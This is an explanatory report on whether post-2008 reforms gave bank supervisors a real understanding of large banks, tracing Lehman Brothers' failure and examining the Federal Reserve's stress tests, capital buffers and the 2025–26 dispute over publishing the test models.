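# Whether post-2008 reforms restored supervisors' understanding of large banks

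## What bank supervisors could not see in 2008

Bank supervisors examine individual banks and can order them to change. In the United States, the Federal Reserve (the central bank) shares most of this work with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. When the financial crisis of 2007–09 began, they and their counterparts abroad had a poor understanding of the largest financial firms. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators from the major economies agreed on common standards called Basel III. Together, these introduced stress tests, a federal research office, plans in which banks describe how they could fail, limits on banks' own risk models, and new rules for derivatives. Some of these measures can help supervisors understand a bank, while others reduce the harm from a bank's mistakes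 whether or not anyone understands it. A measure can be effective for one of these purposes and ineffective for the other.

### What a supervisor does

Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, likens regulation to the rules of the road. Supervisors check that banks follow those rules and watch for dangers the rules did not anticipate. They examine whether a bank understands its own risks, whether its controls work, and whether it has enough capital and ready cash for its business. They can tell a bank to fix a weakness and follow up with a formal enforcement action. Much of this work depends on judgment that takes years to acquire. Barr, a Fed governor who formerly ran its supervision, concedes that before the crisis the Fed's supervision had not kept pace with the size and complexity of the banks, and that catching up took most of the following decade.

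### One small balance sheet

A bank with $100 of assets might have borrowed $94 from depositors and other lenders and raised the other $6 from its shareholders. That $6 is the bank's capital, the part of its funding that it does not owe to anyone. Because of this, capital absorbs losses first. If the assets lose $4 of their value, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors are still covered. If the assets lose $7, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

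A dollar of government bonds is less likely to go bad than a dollar lent to a property developer. Regulators therefore multiply each asset by a number standing for its riskiness, the risk weight, before they compare assets with capital. The weights here are only for illustration:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20 | 0% | $0 |
| Home mortgages | $40 | 50% | $20 |
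| Commercial property loans | $40 | 100% | $40 |
| Total | $100 | | $60 |

The bank has $60 of risk-weighted assets. Its capital ratio is $6 divided by $60, or 10%.

The capital ratio depends heavily on who chooses the weights. They can come from the regulator's standard formula or, if regulators allow it, from an internal model, which is the bank's own statistical model of its risks. If the model weights the property loans at 50% instead of 100%, risk-weighted assets fall to $40 and the capital ratio rises to 15%, even though the loans have not changed. The bank could then return $2 to its shareholders and still report 10%. Because the ratio now reflects the bank's model, a supervisor can learn something about the model from it but may learn nothing about the loans.

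Derivatives make the balance sheet even harder to read. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's survival. Suppose the bank promises to pay another firm $5, the contract's notional amount, if a certain company defaults, and collects ten cents a year in return. At the start the contract is worth roughly nothing, so it barely shows up on the balance sheet, yet one default would consume $5 of the bank's $6 of capital. The other firm is protected only as long as the bank can pay. Before 2008, firms mostly arranged these contracts privately between two parties, which is called trading "over the counter".

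### Lehman Brothers and the four-part gap

Lehman Brothers was a large investment bank that held a great deal of commercial property and relied heavily on short-term borrowing. Its bankruptcy filing on September 15, 2008, was the largest ever at the time. Its main supervisor was the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), under a voluntary programme that the big investment banks had joined after the European Union threatened to regulate them itself. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York saw itself as a possible lender to Lehman, not its regulator.

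After Bear Stearns, a firm very similar to Lehman, nearly collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the New York Fed put teams inside Lehman and received daily reports on its cash position. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, the examiner, Valukas (2010), found no evidence that Lehman had refused any agency's request for information. But nobody recorded a firm's exposures in one place, estimates of its losses came from its own models, officials could not see the links between firms, and nobody knew what a large failure would involve.

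In 2008, many banks could not quickly and accurately total their exposures, the amounts they stood to lose on particular borrowers, trading partners or kinds of asset, across business lines and subsidiaries, so supervisors could not get those totals from them. This failure led to *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), a standard from the Basel Committee, the international body that also writes the Basel accords. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), by supervisors from seven countries, describes a firm that could total its exposure to one large trading partner within a day but needed the figure for a dozen or more in the autumn of 2008. The weakness has outlasted the crisis. The principles set the largest global banks a deadline of January 2016, but the Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting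 the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) found only two of 31 in full compliance, although most of the rest came close on most points. The Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) still listed producing quick, complete reports on request as a significant hurdle for some banks, above all in a crisis.

The SEC and the New York Fed knew about different problems with Lehman's liquidity, but Valukas found that neither agency told the other. On September 10, 2008, Lehman announced that it had a liquidity pool of about $41 billion in cash and assets it could quickly turn into cash. An internal document from the day before shows that it had already pledged $15 billion of this to the banks that processed its trades. The SEC had known since June about a $2 billion deposit at Citibank that Lehman could not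 in practice withdraw. The New York Fed had known since July, at the latest, about $5 billion pledged to JPMorgan. By September 12, Lehman had less than $2 billion that it could readily turn into cash.

The SEC missed another $50 billion altogether. A firm can borrow by selling securities and promising to buy them back a few days later. This is called a repo, and the firm's accounts normally show it as a loan. Lehman used an accounting technicality, which it called Repo 105, to record some of these loans as sales. This took the assets off its balance sheet just before it reported its figures at the end of each quarter, and they came back soon afterwards. Repo 105 cut Lehman's reported leverage (its assets relative to its capital) by nearly two points, and Lehman itself treated a change of a tenth of a point as material. Valukas saw no sign that the SEC had asked even basic questions that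 might have uncovered it.

Lehman's own estimates of its potential losses were no better a guide. The SEC's programme required the firm to run stress tests, which estimate losses under bad conditions, but Lehman left out many of its riskiest assets, including commercial property. The results it shared with the SEC showed losses below $4 billion in every case. When Lehman experimentally put the missing assets back in, one test showed losses of $9.4 billion and another $13.4 billion. Valukas judged that Lehman's risk models calculated accurately and had warned that the firm was over its limits. The problem was that Lehman chose which assets to test, and the SEC accepted the results even though it knew about the omission.

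The last Friday before Lehman's bankruptcy showed how little anyone could say independently about the firm's condition. Bankers from the biggest Wall Street firms met at the New York Fed that day and could not agree whether Lehman was solvent. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which a 2009 law created to investigate the crisis, describes the dispute in its chapter *September 2008*. The answer depended on the value of Lehman's property. If it was worth half of what the firm's books showed, which the commission thought likely in that market, Lehman had no capital left. Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, told the commission that there was no hole in its capital, but Fed chairman Ben Bernanke believed there was one. Jamie Dimon, who ran JPMorgan, said of Lehman's solvency, "I still could not answer that question."

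Officials also could not tell who else would be hurt if Lehman failed. Lehman was party to 906,000 derivatives under 6,120 master agreements (the contracts that set the terms between two trading partners), with a notional value of about $35 trillion, according to Metrick (2019). Notional value greatly overstates what anyone could lose, but no figure for the potential losses was available. Investment banks published the number of contracts they held and their own estimates of what these were worth. They did not publish the terms or the counterparties, so officials could not work out who would be owed how much, or when.

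In August 2008 Patrick Parkinson, a senior Fed economist, warned colleagues that no sensible plan was possible without information about Lehman's derivatives. New York Fed officials were "very reluctant" to ask for the master agreements governing those contracts, because the request would send a "huge negative signal" to the market. According to the FCIC, Parkinson was still circulating a draft letter to Lehman's chief executive, Richard Fuld, in September, and Lehman failed before the effort produced results. Supervisors who wait until a crisis to request such information may no longer be able to do so safely.

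No one had a workable idea of what Lehman's failure would be like, either. Fleming and Sarkar (2014), in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, count 209 subsidiaries in 21 countries and say the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions were involved. Lehman had deliberately avoided planning for bankruptcy, partly for fear of bringing it on, and hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before it filed. Officials at the Fed and the Treasury had begun to write a plan for the failure of an investment bank only in the month of the filing. By one estimate, the abrupt filing destroyed as much as $75 billion of value. Fleming and Sarkar also record a dissenting view that the loss on derivatives, a large part of that total, was not substantial, because trading partners had at first overstated their claims.

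Some consequences of Lehman's failure were unexpected. Hedge funds that had let its London arm reuse their securities discovered that they were ordinary creditors with no access to their own positions. Clients of other London firms then withdrew from similar arrangements, and those firms lost funding they had counted on. Yet the Senior Supervisors Group reported a year later that the unwinding of Lehman's derivatives had been far less disruptive than regulators had feared. That assessment was early, since Fleming and Sarkar found that large institutions' contracts took several years just to terminate. Still, officials had overestimated one danger and missed another, roughly as one would expect of people who lacked an overall view of the financial system.

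### Understanding and limits

In this report, understanding a bank means being able to see its exposures, estimate its losses without relying on the bank's own estimate, and foresee what would happen if it failed. A limit is a rule that reduces the harm from a bank's errors whether or not supervisors understand the bank.

The supervisor of the small bank in the earlier example doubts that its property loans are worth $40 but has no means of valuing them. It orders the bank to raise another $10 from shareholders and keep the money in government bonds. The bank now has $16 of capital and can lose $16 on the loans instead of $6. The supervisor has imposed a limit without learning anything more about the loans. Had it gone through the loan files, appraised the buildings and concluded that the loans were worth $28, it would have understood that the bank was already insolvent with $6 of capital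 and that an extra $10 would be enough to cover the shortfall.

A limit is useful because it requires little knowledge and protects against losses that nobody has thought of. But someone has to pick the $10, and they can only guess if they can't see the loans. If the loans lose $20, the bank fails anyway. A flat requirement also gives the bank a reason to make the riskiest loans in the category, since these usually pay more interest for the same capital.

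Understanding a bank does little good if supervisors do not act on what they know. In October 2007, SEC staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a risk limit that it had recently raised and had once described to them as binding. They asked whether the right people inside Lehman knew about the breach, but did nothing more. Valukas put part of the blame on a split between the agencies, which better information would not have fixed. The Fed had the skills to supervise such a firm but no authority over it, while the SEC had the authority and may have lacked the skills.

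The reforms addressed all four parts of the gap. For scattered exposures, they introduced risk data principles, a worldwide system of identification codes for the parties to financial contracts, and the Office of Financial Research. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* explains that Congress created the office because policymakers had lacked data. To reduce dependence on banks' own loss estimates, the Fed followed an emergency exercise in 2009 with annual stress tests built on its own models, and the Basel accord limited how far internal models could lower a bank's risk-weighted assets. To address hidden links, regulators required firms to report derivatives to central databases and to pass many of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. To make the next large failure easier to understand, Dodd-Frank required big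 banks to write living wills, which are plans for winding themselves up without a rescue. Regulators also required more capital, which limits banks but doesn't close any part of the gap.

That last change makes the others harder to judge. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) puts the capital ratios of large US banks at roughly 5% around the time of the crisis and 12% or more now. A bank with that much capital can survive a shock that its supervisor neither foresaw nor could have measured, just as the small bank with $16 can absorb a $10 loss on loans that nobody valued. Public money can also keep a bank alive. Most of the major global firms needed some form of assistance in the crisis, according to the Senior Supervisors Group, but that assistance hardly improved supervisors' understanding of the firms that survived. So a bank's survival does not, on its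 own, show that its supervisor understood it. Better evidence would be that the supervisor had found the exposure and made its own estimate of the loss before the shock.

Officials can foresee a firm's failure without understanding its ties to other firms. On June 13, 2008, Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, wrote to Bernanke that the only question about Lehman was when and how it would go out of business. When Lehman failed three months later, his colleagues were still trying to find out whom it owed.

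## The Federal Reserve's stress tests

A supervisory stress test is a regulator's estimate of how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession and how much capital it would have left. The Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators published the results of their first one on May 7, 2009, less than eight months after Lehman's bankruptcy. The Fed now runs the test every year and uses it to help decide how much capital each large US bank must hold. The Fed chooses what the test includes and makes the estimates itself, whereas Lehman chose what to include in its own tests.

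### The emergency test of 2009

In early 2009, investors did not know how much more the large banks would lose, and many of the banks could not convincingly tell them. The regulators therefore examined all 19 US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banking groups) with more than $100 billion of assets. Together these held two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. Bernanke (2009) says in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that more than 150 examiners and analysts worked on the review for ten weeks. They examined the loans, securities and trading positions of all 19 companies at the same time, whereas an ordinary examination looks at one line of business at one firm.

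The regulators wrote two scenarios for the economy over 2009 and 2010. One followed the consensus of forecasters, and the other had a deeper recession and a steeper fall in house prices. Each firm estimated its own losses and revenue in both scenarios. The regulators gave the firms ranges of loss rates to start from, such as 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages in the worse scenario. A firm that wanted to use a rate outside a range had to produce evidence.

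Examiners then checked the submissions for missing information and over-optimistic assumptions, and their talks with managers led to many corrections. Where they still disagreed with a firm, they changed its loss rates, based partly on comparisons with other firms' results. They also collected mortgage data, including borrowers' credit scores and loan sizes relative to home values, from every firm in a single format and ran the data through their own statistical models.

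The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years in the worse scenario. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, a higher rate than US commercial banks had suffered in any two years since 1920, including the Depression. Ten of the firms needed more common equity, the money that belongs to ordinary shareholders, with a total shortfall of $185 billion as of the end of 2008. By May, they had sold assets, converted other securities into common equity and earned more than the scenario assumed, which left $75 billion to raise by November.

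Nine of the ten raised the money privately, according to Barr. The tenth, the car lender GMAC (now Ally), turned to the Treasury. Bank shares recovered, and the cost of insuring against a large bank's default returned to its level before the worst of the crisis. It is hard to say how much the information contributed, because the Treasury had promised capital to any firm that could not raise its own. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, thinks that promise played a big role.

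Three New York Fed economists, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, found that investors had largely worked out which firms would fall short before the announcement, but not by how much. Shares did worse at firms with larger shortfalls than expected. The test therefore gave investors some new information, though less than its reputation suggests.

Supervisors gained a way to compare banks. An examiner who sees only one bank's property loans has little basis for judging whether a projected loss of 6% is realistic. With comparable figures from 19 banks, the unusual ones stand out, and Bernanke counted this among the main lessons of the exercise. He also acknowledged that the exercise did not cover some risks, including a shortage of cash like Lehman's.

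### From emergency exercise to capital requirement

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Fed to test large banks every year. In 2011, the Fed added a broader review of banks' capital plans, the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review. According to Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner's *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2015), each bank told the Fed what dividends and share buybacks it wanted to make over the next two years. It also submitted its own stress tests, including one on a scenario it had designed around its particular weaknesses.

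The Fed could object to a bank's capital plan on quantitative grounds, if the bank's projected capital fell too low, or on qualitative grounds, if the bank assessed its own risks and capital needs poorly. After either kind of objection, the bank could pay its shareholders only what the Fed approved. The Fed published no results for individual banks in 2011. It began publishing them in 2012, and in 2013 it also began naming the banks whose plans it had rejected and giving brief reasons.

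Banks complained that the review was unpredictable, that it was separate from the ordinary capital rules, and that its qualitative part was subjective. In 2020, the Fed responded by replacing the yearly verdict with a stress capital buffer, which is extra capital that it calculates for each bank from the test results. It also dropped the qualitative objection.

### How the annual test works

The Fed first writes the scenario. In the 2026 version (Federal Reserve, 2026), US unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10% and the economy shrinks by 4.6%. House prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. Interest rates also fall, as they usually do in a recession. Unemployment must peak at 10% or more in every year's scenario, however low it starts. A test that only made current conditions somewhat worse would be too easy at the top of a boom, when borrowers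 look safest and banks are taking the most risk.

Banks then supply detailed data on their loans, securities and trading positions, mostly through regular reports to the Fed. The Fed's models combine the data with the scenario to project losses on each type of loan. Other models project revenue, because a bank still collects interest and fees in a recession and can use them to absorb losses. Eight banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to market prices. Those eight and two others, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, must absorb the default of the counterparty, or trading partner, whose failure would cost them most.

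Finally, the Fed projects each bank's capital in every quarter for a little over two years. Suppose it projects that the small bank from the previous section, with $6 of capital and $60 of risk-weighted assets, loses $4 on its loans and earns $2.80 before those losses. The bank's capital falls by $1.20 to $4.80, and its capital ratio falls from 10% to 8%. The Fed publishes the lowest ratio that each bank reaches.

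The Fed's method is much more independent of the banks than it was in 2009, when regulators started from the banks' own estimates, but it is still only partly independent because the banks supply the data. If a bank has misclassified its loans or lost track of some exposures, the Fed's model will use the same faulty data. That is a real possibility because most of the largest global banks still do not fully comply with the Basel Committee's principles on risk data.

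The stress test uses more information than an ordinary capital ratio. Risk weights are applied separately to each asset a bank owns today. The test also accounts for the bank's future earnings and for many kinds of loans going bad together. Even the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants the Fed to be more open about its models, treats these as benefits of stress testing.

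### One bank's buffer

A bank's stress capital buffer is the projected fall in its CET1 ratio plus a year's planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5%. The CET1 ratio counts only the highest-quality capital, mostly common equity. Citigroup's current buffer comes from the 2025 test, in which its ratio fell by 3.2 percentage points (S&P Global, 2026). The other figures below come from the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), except the dividend figure, which is the buffer minus the fall.

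| Citigroup | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Projected fall in CET1 ratio | 3.2% |
| A year's dividends | about 0.4% |
| **Stress capital buffer** | **3.6%** |
| Minimum for every bank | 4.5% |
| Surcharge for the most important global banks | 3.5% |
| **Total requirement** | **11.6%** |

At the end of 2025, Citigroup's CET1 ratio was 13.2%, 1.6 points above its requirement of 11.6%. If it fell below the requirement, the bank would face automatic limits on dividends, buybacks and some bonuses. In the 2026 test, its ratio fell by only 2.9 points. With the same dividends, that would make its stress capital buffer about 3.3%, but the Fed has frozen all buffers until 2027 while it takes public comments on its models. From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results, under rules that the Board passed by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test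 reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

The stress capital buffer is a limit, but the Fed bases its size on an estimate of each bank's losses. DB USA, a US arm of Deutsche Bank, has a buffer of 11.5%, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo have buffers of 2.5%.

Those three banks are at the 2.5% floor. Of the 31 banks whose buffers come from a test, 12 are at that level. If the Fed projected a somewhat smaller fall in capital for one of them, its requirement would stay the same. For these banks the buffer is a fixed minimum, and the Fed's understanding of them affects it only if the Fed finds a danger large enough to raise it above the floor.

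### The results for 2026

Under the 2026 test's scenario, the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined CET1 ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recover to 12.7% by the end of the period. Every bank would stay above the 4.5% minimum. First Citizens would come closest to it, with its ratio dropping from 11.2% to 6.7%. Charles Schwab's ratio would never fall below its starting point, because the Fed projects that it would earn far more than it would lose.

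According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), loans account for $625 billion of the losses, and credit cards alone for $203 billion. Trading and counterparty losses at the ten banks that face those parts of the test come to $37 billion. The loss rates are very different from those of 2009:

| Type of loan | 2009 test | 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
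| First mortgages | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| Second mortgages and home equity loans | 13.8% | 3.2% |
| Loans to companies | 6.1% | 9.0% |
| Commercial property | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Credit cards | 22.5% | 17.1% |
| All loans | 9.1% | 6.9% |

The two tests cover different banks and slightly different lengths of time, but these differences can't explain so large a change in the mortgage loss rate. The 1.5% rate may well be right, since lenders became much stricter after 2008. But it is very low for a scenario in which house prices fall by 30% and unemployment reaches 10%, and the estimate depends on the Fed's mortgage data and models being sound.

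The tables for individual banks contain the kind of independent estimate that supervisors lacked in 2008. They are more detailed for some banks than for others. Projected losses on loans to companies range from 3.4% to 48.5%, which suggests that the models pick up large differences in what banks hold. But ten banks have the same projected loss rate on credit cards, 17.4%, probably because the Fed used a common rate for most of them instead of one built from each bank's own accounts.

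The results depend as much on projected revenue as on projected losses. The Fed projects that the 32 banks would earn $719 billion before losses over the whole period, almost exactly enough to cover the losses and the money set aside for bad loans. Capital dips during the period because the losses arrive sooner than the revenue. If the revenue estimate were 10% too high, the banks would have $72 billion less than projected, which is more than the test's trading, counterparty and securities losses combined.

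The revenue estimates have been rising. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) points out that the projected fall in the combined ratio shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026 because of higher projected revenue, not lower losses. The Fed's account of the past year is similar. Loan losses increased, partly because banks had lent more, but banks also earned more interest in 2025. The Fed's models project higher income in a recession for banks that have recently done well.

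Some of the change could come from the mix of banks, since only 22 took part in 2025. But S&P Global found that more than two-thirds of the 2026 participants had a smaller fall than in their own previous tests. These banks may be stronger, or a good year may have made the models' projections for a bad year too optimistic. The minimum for unemployment exists to prevent the same problem in projected losses.

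### Whether the results were news

Researchers cannot easily observe what supervisors learn from a test, so most studies have looked at investors. If share prices move when the Fed publishes its results, the results probably contain something investors did not know.

Flannery and colleagues, two of whom worked at the New York Fed, studied nine dates between 2009 and 2015 on which the Fed published stress test results. For each bank, they estimated how its shares normally moved with the market and measured how far they departed from that pattern over three days. Earlier studies had averaged these departures across banks and found mixed results. In an average, good news for one bank cancels out bad news for another. If five banks' shares rise by 3% and five fall by 3%, the average is zero even though investors have learned a lot.

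Flannery and colleagues found that tested banks' share returns differed from expected returns by an average of 2.75%, ignoring direction. The difference was larger than normal on all nine dates, and statistically significantly so on seven. Trading volume also rose. The effect was stronger for riskier banks and those with more debt, where one would expect outside information to be most useful. Shares of large banks that the Fed had not tested moved by 2.38%, so much of the news seems to have concerned the industry as a whole.

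One study found that the market for insurance against bank defaults barely reacted to the stress tests after 2009. It suggests that investors may have thought the scenarios too unlikely to affect the chance of a default. It also notes that nearly all the dates it examined fell in calm years, when few banks failed the review.

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) were more sceptical. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, published by the Office of Financial Research, compared the losses the Fed projected in successive years for each type of loan at the same 18 banks. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014, where 1 would mean that one year's figures predicted the next year's perfectly.

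These numbers are weaker evidence against the tests than they seem, because much of the correlation reflects bank size. A bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will have larger mortgage losses every year. When Glasserman and Tangirala compared loss rates instead of dollar amounts, the correlation between 2013 and 2014 was 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme figure for Goldman Sachs. That is still high, and it was higher than the year before. But some correlation is expected because banks' loan books change slowly, and a test whose results varied wildly from year to year would be worse.

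Glasserman and Tangirala found stronger evidence when they compared the results the Fed published in 2014 for an "adverse" scenario and a "severely adverse" one. Each scenario consisted of 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could easily have hurt different banks in different ways. Yet each bank's loss rates in one scenario were almost a straight-line function of its loss rates in the other. Bank of America's losses, for instance, were a little over 25% worse in the harsher scenario across all seven types of loan. Glasserman and Tangirala concluded that the pattern came from the testing process and did not reflect how banks would really respond.

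They also checked how share prices moved on the day after the 2014 results and found no significant relationship with the projected losses. They tested whether banks with worse results did worse on that one day, while Flannery and colleagues tested whether shares moved unusually in either direction. Both findings could be true if investors reacted to something other than the loss figures. But Flannery and colleagues also found that, from 2013, publishing the test results tended to move shares more than the decisions on capital plans about a week later, which suggests that investors did care about the numbers.

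*Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, a newer study by Ahnert et al., compares banks that passed with banks that failed. On average, the gains from the many passes outweighed the losses from the few failures, although a single failure could be costly. Ahnert et al. advise caution because only 31 of their 392 share-price observations were failures.

None of this research can settle what supervisors learned. The Fed may have known for months about a problem that surprises investors on publication day. Investors may also not react to a figure that the Fed could not have calculated before it had the banks' loan data.

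### The Fed's estimates and the banks' own

Under Dodd-Frank, banks also had to run the Fed's scenario through their own models and publish the results. Comparing these results with the Fed's can help both sides find mistakes. If the Fed projects much larger losses than the bank does, the bank may be underestimating its risks, or the Fed may have misunderstood the business.

In 2009, regulators mostly found errors in the banks' own estimates, and often corrected assumptions that were too optimistic. Since then, there has been at least one clear case of an error in the Fed's estimates. Morgan Stanley challenged the buffer that the Fed gave it in 2025, and the Fed agreed to recalculate it. In its methodology for the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) says that, in line with that decision, it changed how its models treat loans that banks value at market prices and the default of a bank's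 largest counterparty. The episode shows that a bank can be well placed to notice errors in an independent estimate, but banks have little reason to report errors that work in their favour.

The banks' estimates and the Fed's may also become less independent over time. Glasserman and Tangirala point out that banks have an incentive to align their internal risk assessments with the Fed's. A bank that does so can predict its capital requirement more easily, but supervisors then learn very little from its agreement with the Fed, because both could be missing the same risk.

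Any model of this type assumes that a bank's losses and revenue can be predicted from variables such as unemployment and house prices. Kupiec (2020), in *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments*, found that in US data the relationship between such variables and banks' performance was weak at best. Kupiec was writing about the International Monetary Fund and World Bank's tests of whole banking systems. The Fed has much more detailed data on individual loans, which should help, but it cannot easily check its projections against actual results because they are for a hypothetical recession.

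### What the test leaves out

The annual test treats each bank more or less separately. Suppose a large hedge fund fails while it owes money to five banks. The banks seize the bonds the fund had pledged as collateral and all try to sell them at once, so the price drops. A sixth bank, which never dealt with the fund, now has losses on the same bonds. Its lenders become nervous and withdraw their money, so it has to sell too.

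The Fed's market shock includes a sharp fall in prices, but the Fed sets the size of the fall in advance and does not estimate how much further prices would drop because of the banks' own actions. The test also includes the default of a bank's largest counterparty, but it calculates only the loss to that bank, not how the damage would spread to other firms. Damage of this kind surprised officials after Lehman failed.

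Glasserman and Tangirala suggested that the Fed extend the test to cover these effects, along with the ways a shortage of cash can turn into a shortage of capital. They ranked this as their most difficult proposal. The Fed would need to know who owes what to whom and to model how people behave when they are frightened. A simpler proposal was to run more scenarios and make them more varied. The main scenario is always a deep recession. In 2025 and 2026 it included falling interest rates, so it could not show which banks would suffer most if rates rose.

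The Fed adopted part of this idea in its exploratory scenarios, which do not affect any bank's capital requirement. According to Barr, they have included stagflation (high inflation in a weak economy) and the failure of large nonbank financial firms, such as hedge funds.

Stagflation is a useful addition because it breaks the usual link between recessions and low interest rates. Hedge fund failures help because, in the annual test, each bank loses its own largest counterparty, which may differ from bank to bank. When the Fed instead has the same large funds fail for all the banks, it can see whether several banks depend on the same few borrowers, which a bank cannot discover from its own records. The exercise still does not capture full contagion unless the Fed also models how the banks respond.

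Because nothing depends on the results, the Fed can try unusual scenarios quickly, and banks gain little by arranging their business to do well in them. But a bank with a bad result does not have to raise capital, so supervisors may understand the danger better and still need another way to make the bank deal with it.

### The end of the qualitative objection

Before 2020, the Fed could require a bank to address weaknesses that the quantitative results did not capture. The qualitative part of the capital plan review covered how a bank identified its risks, designed its own scenarios and decided how much capital it needed. A bank with ample capital could still fail the review, as Citigroup did in 2014 because of shortcomings in its internal processes that had little to do with its projected losses. Glasserman and Tangirala call this result the biggest surprise of that year's announcement.

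The Fed's models cannot correct for a bank that does not know what it owns. The qualitative review addressed that problem directly. A bank that neglected it risked a public rejection and a block on payouts to its shareholders, which gave it a much stronger incentive to fix its data systems than a critical letter from an examiner would.

The banks, however, reasonably complained that they could not be sure in advance what standard they had to meet. Some held extra capital just to be safe. Fed examiners still assess how banks plan their capital, but regulators normally keep examination findings confidential, and a poor finding does not automatically stop a dividend.

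Barr thinks the 2020 change may have made the test less useful. In his view, it narrowed the range of facts the Fed considers when it judges a bank's capital and left the Fed less able to allow for an unusual business. He is not neutral, since he has also opposed the Fed's later changes to the test, but the 2020 change would clearly affect a case like Citigroup's. Under the present rules, a bank with the same weaknesses would receive a buffer based on its projected losses, and the public would probably never hear about the weaknesses.

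## The dispute over publishing the stress test models

When the Federal Reserve tied capital requirements to the stress test in 2020, its models began to work like regulations, because a change to one equation could require a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital. US agencies normally have to publish a draft of a regulation and respond to public comments on it, a procedure called notice and comment. The Fed had not used this procedure for its models or its yearly scenarios. Banks argued that it should, and in September 2026 the Fed committed to doing so every year. The change gives banks a say in how the Fed estimates their losses, although the test helps supervisors understand banks mainly by giving them an independent estimate.

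### From the lawsuit to the final rules

In December 2024, the Fed announced that it would revise the test, citing recent changes in administrative law. Banking groups sued soon afterwards, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Barr explains that they objected to the test's role in setting capital requirements and to its secrecy, and wanted the Fed to release its models and scenarios in draft.

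The Fed then moved towards the banks' position. In April 2025, it proposed basing each bank's stress capital buffer on the average of two years' results. That version would have first averaged the 2024 and 2025 results, as the Federal Reserve (2025) said in August.

Two more proposals followed on October 24, 2025. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), one covers the models, the design of scenarios and a new process for public comment, and the other covers the scenarios for the 2026 test. The Fed released the details of its models along with the proposals, so the details became public before anyone could comment on whether to publish them.

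In February 2026, the Fed froze every bank's buffer until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, wanted to use public feedback to correct deficiencies in the models before the Fed used them to set new requirements. The Fed still ran the 2026 test, but the results did not affect buffers. It mostly reused the 2025 models instead of the new versions it had proposed in October 2025, according to PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026).

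In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that the freeze left requirements at "outdated levels" when the Fed could have used the new results. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists several banks, including Santander's US arm, that did not take part in the 2025 test, so their buffers still come from the 2024 test and reflect what they held at the end of 2023.

One advantage of the freeze was that banks had little reason to rearrange their holdings to improve their results, since the results would not change their requirements. They had time to do so, because the Fed had published its proposed scenarios more than two months before the date of the balance sheets it would test. *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports that Governor Lisa Cook noted this danger and thought the freeze reduced it for 2026.

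The Fed announced the final rules on September 30, 2026. Chairman Kevin Warsh, his predecessor Jerome Powell and four other governors voted for them, according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) voting record. Barr cast the only vote against them.

### What the final rules require

The Fed must now ask for public comment every year on its scenarios and on any material change to its models. Fed staff explained in a memo on the October proposal, Federal Reserve (2025), that the Fed would take comments on a model change before using the changed model in a test. Smaller changes do not need comment, so the public's chance to comment on a change depends on whether the Fed considers it material.

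The rules also change the test's calendar to allow time for comments. The October proposal would have moved the balance sheet snapshot from December 31 to September 30. If the Fed publishes its scenarios in October, as it did in 2025, banks cannot adjust their holdings to them before a September snapshot. They can still adjust to the models, which change less from year to year.

*美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), by the Chinese financial journalist 鲍, describes two other requirements. Banks with large trading operations will face two sudden market shocks each year instead of one, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss. From 2028, the Fed will average the two latest results of any bank that took the test in consecutive years.

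The final rules closely follow the proposals but differ substantially on when averaging starts. The Fed chose 2028 so that the average would include only results from models that had been through public comment. The proposal would have used two years of results from the old models.

On the day it announced the final rules, the Fed also reopened one of the models, requesting comments on a new way to project noninterest income, which banks earn from fees, trading and other business besides lending. It wants the model to reflect differences in how banks make their money.

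### The case for publication

Bowman and the banks' associations argue partly from fairness, saying that a bank that has to hold more capital because of a calculation should be able to check and challenge it. In the ABA Banking Journal's (2025) report on the October vote, Bowman complains of limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and the lack of "any meaningful appeals process". She was disappointed that it took a lawsuit to make the Fed act.

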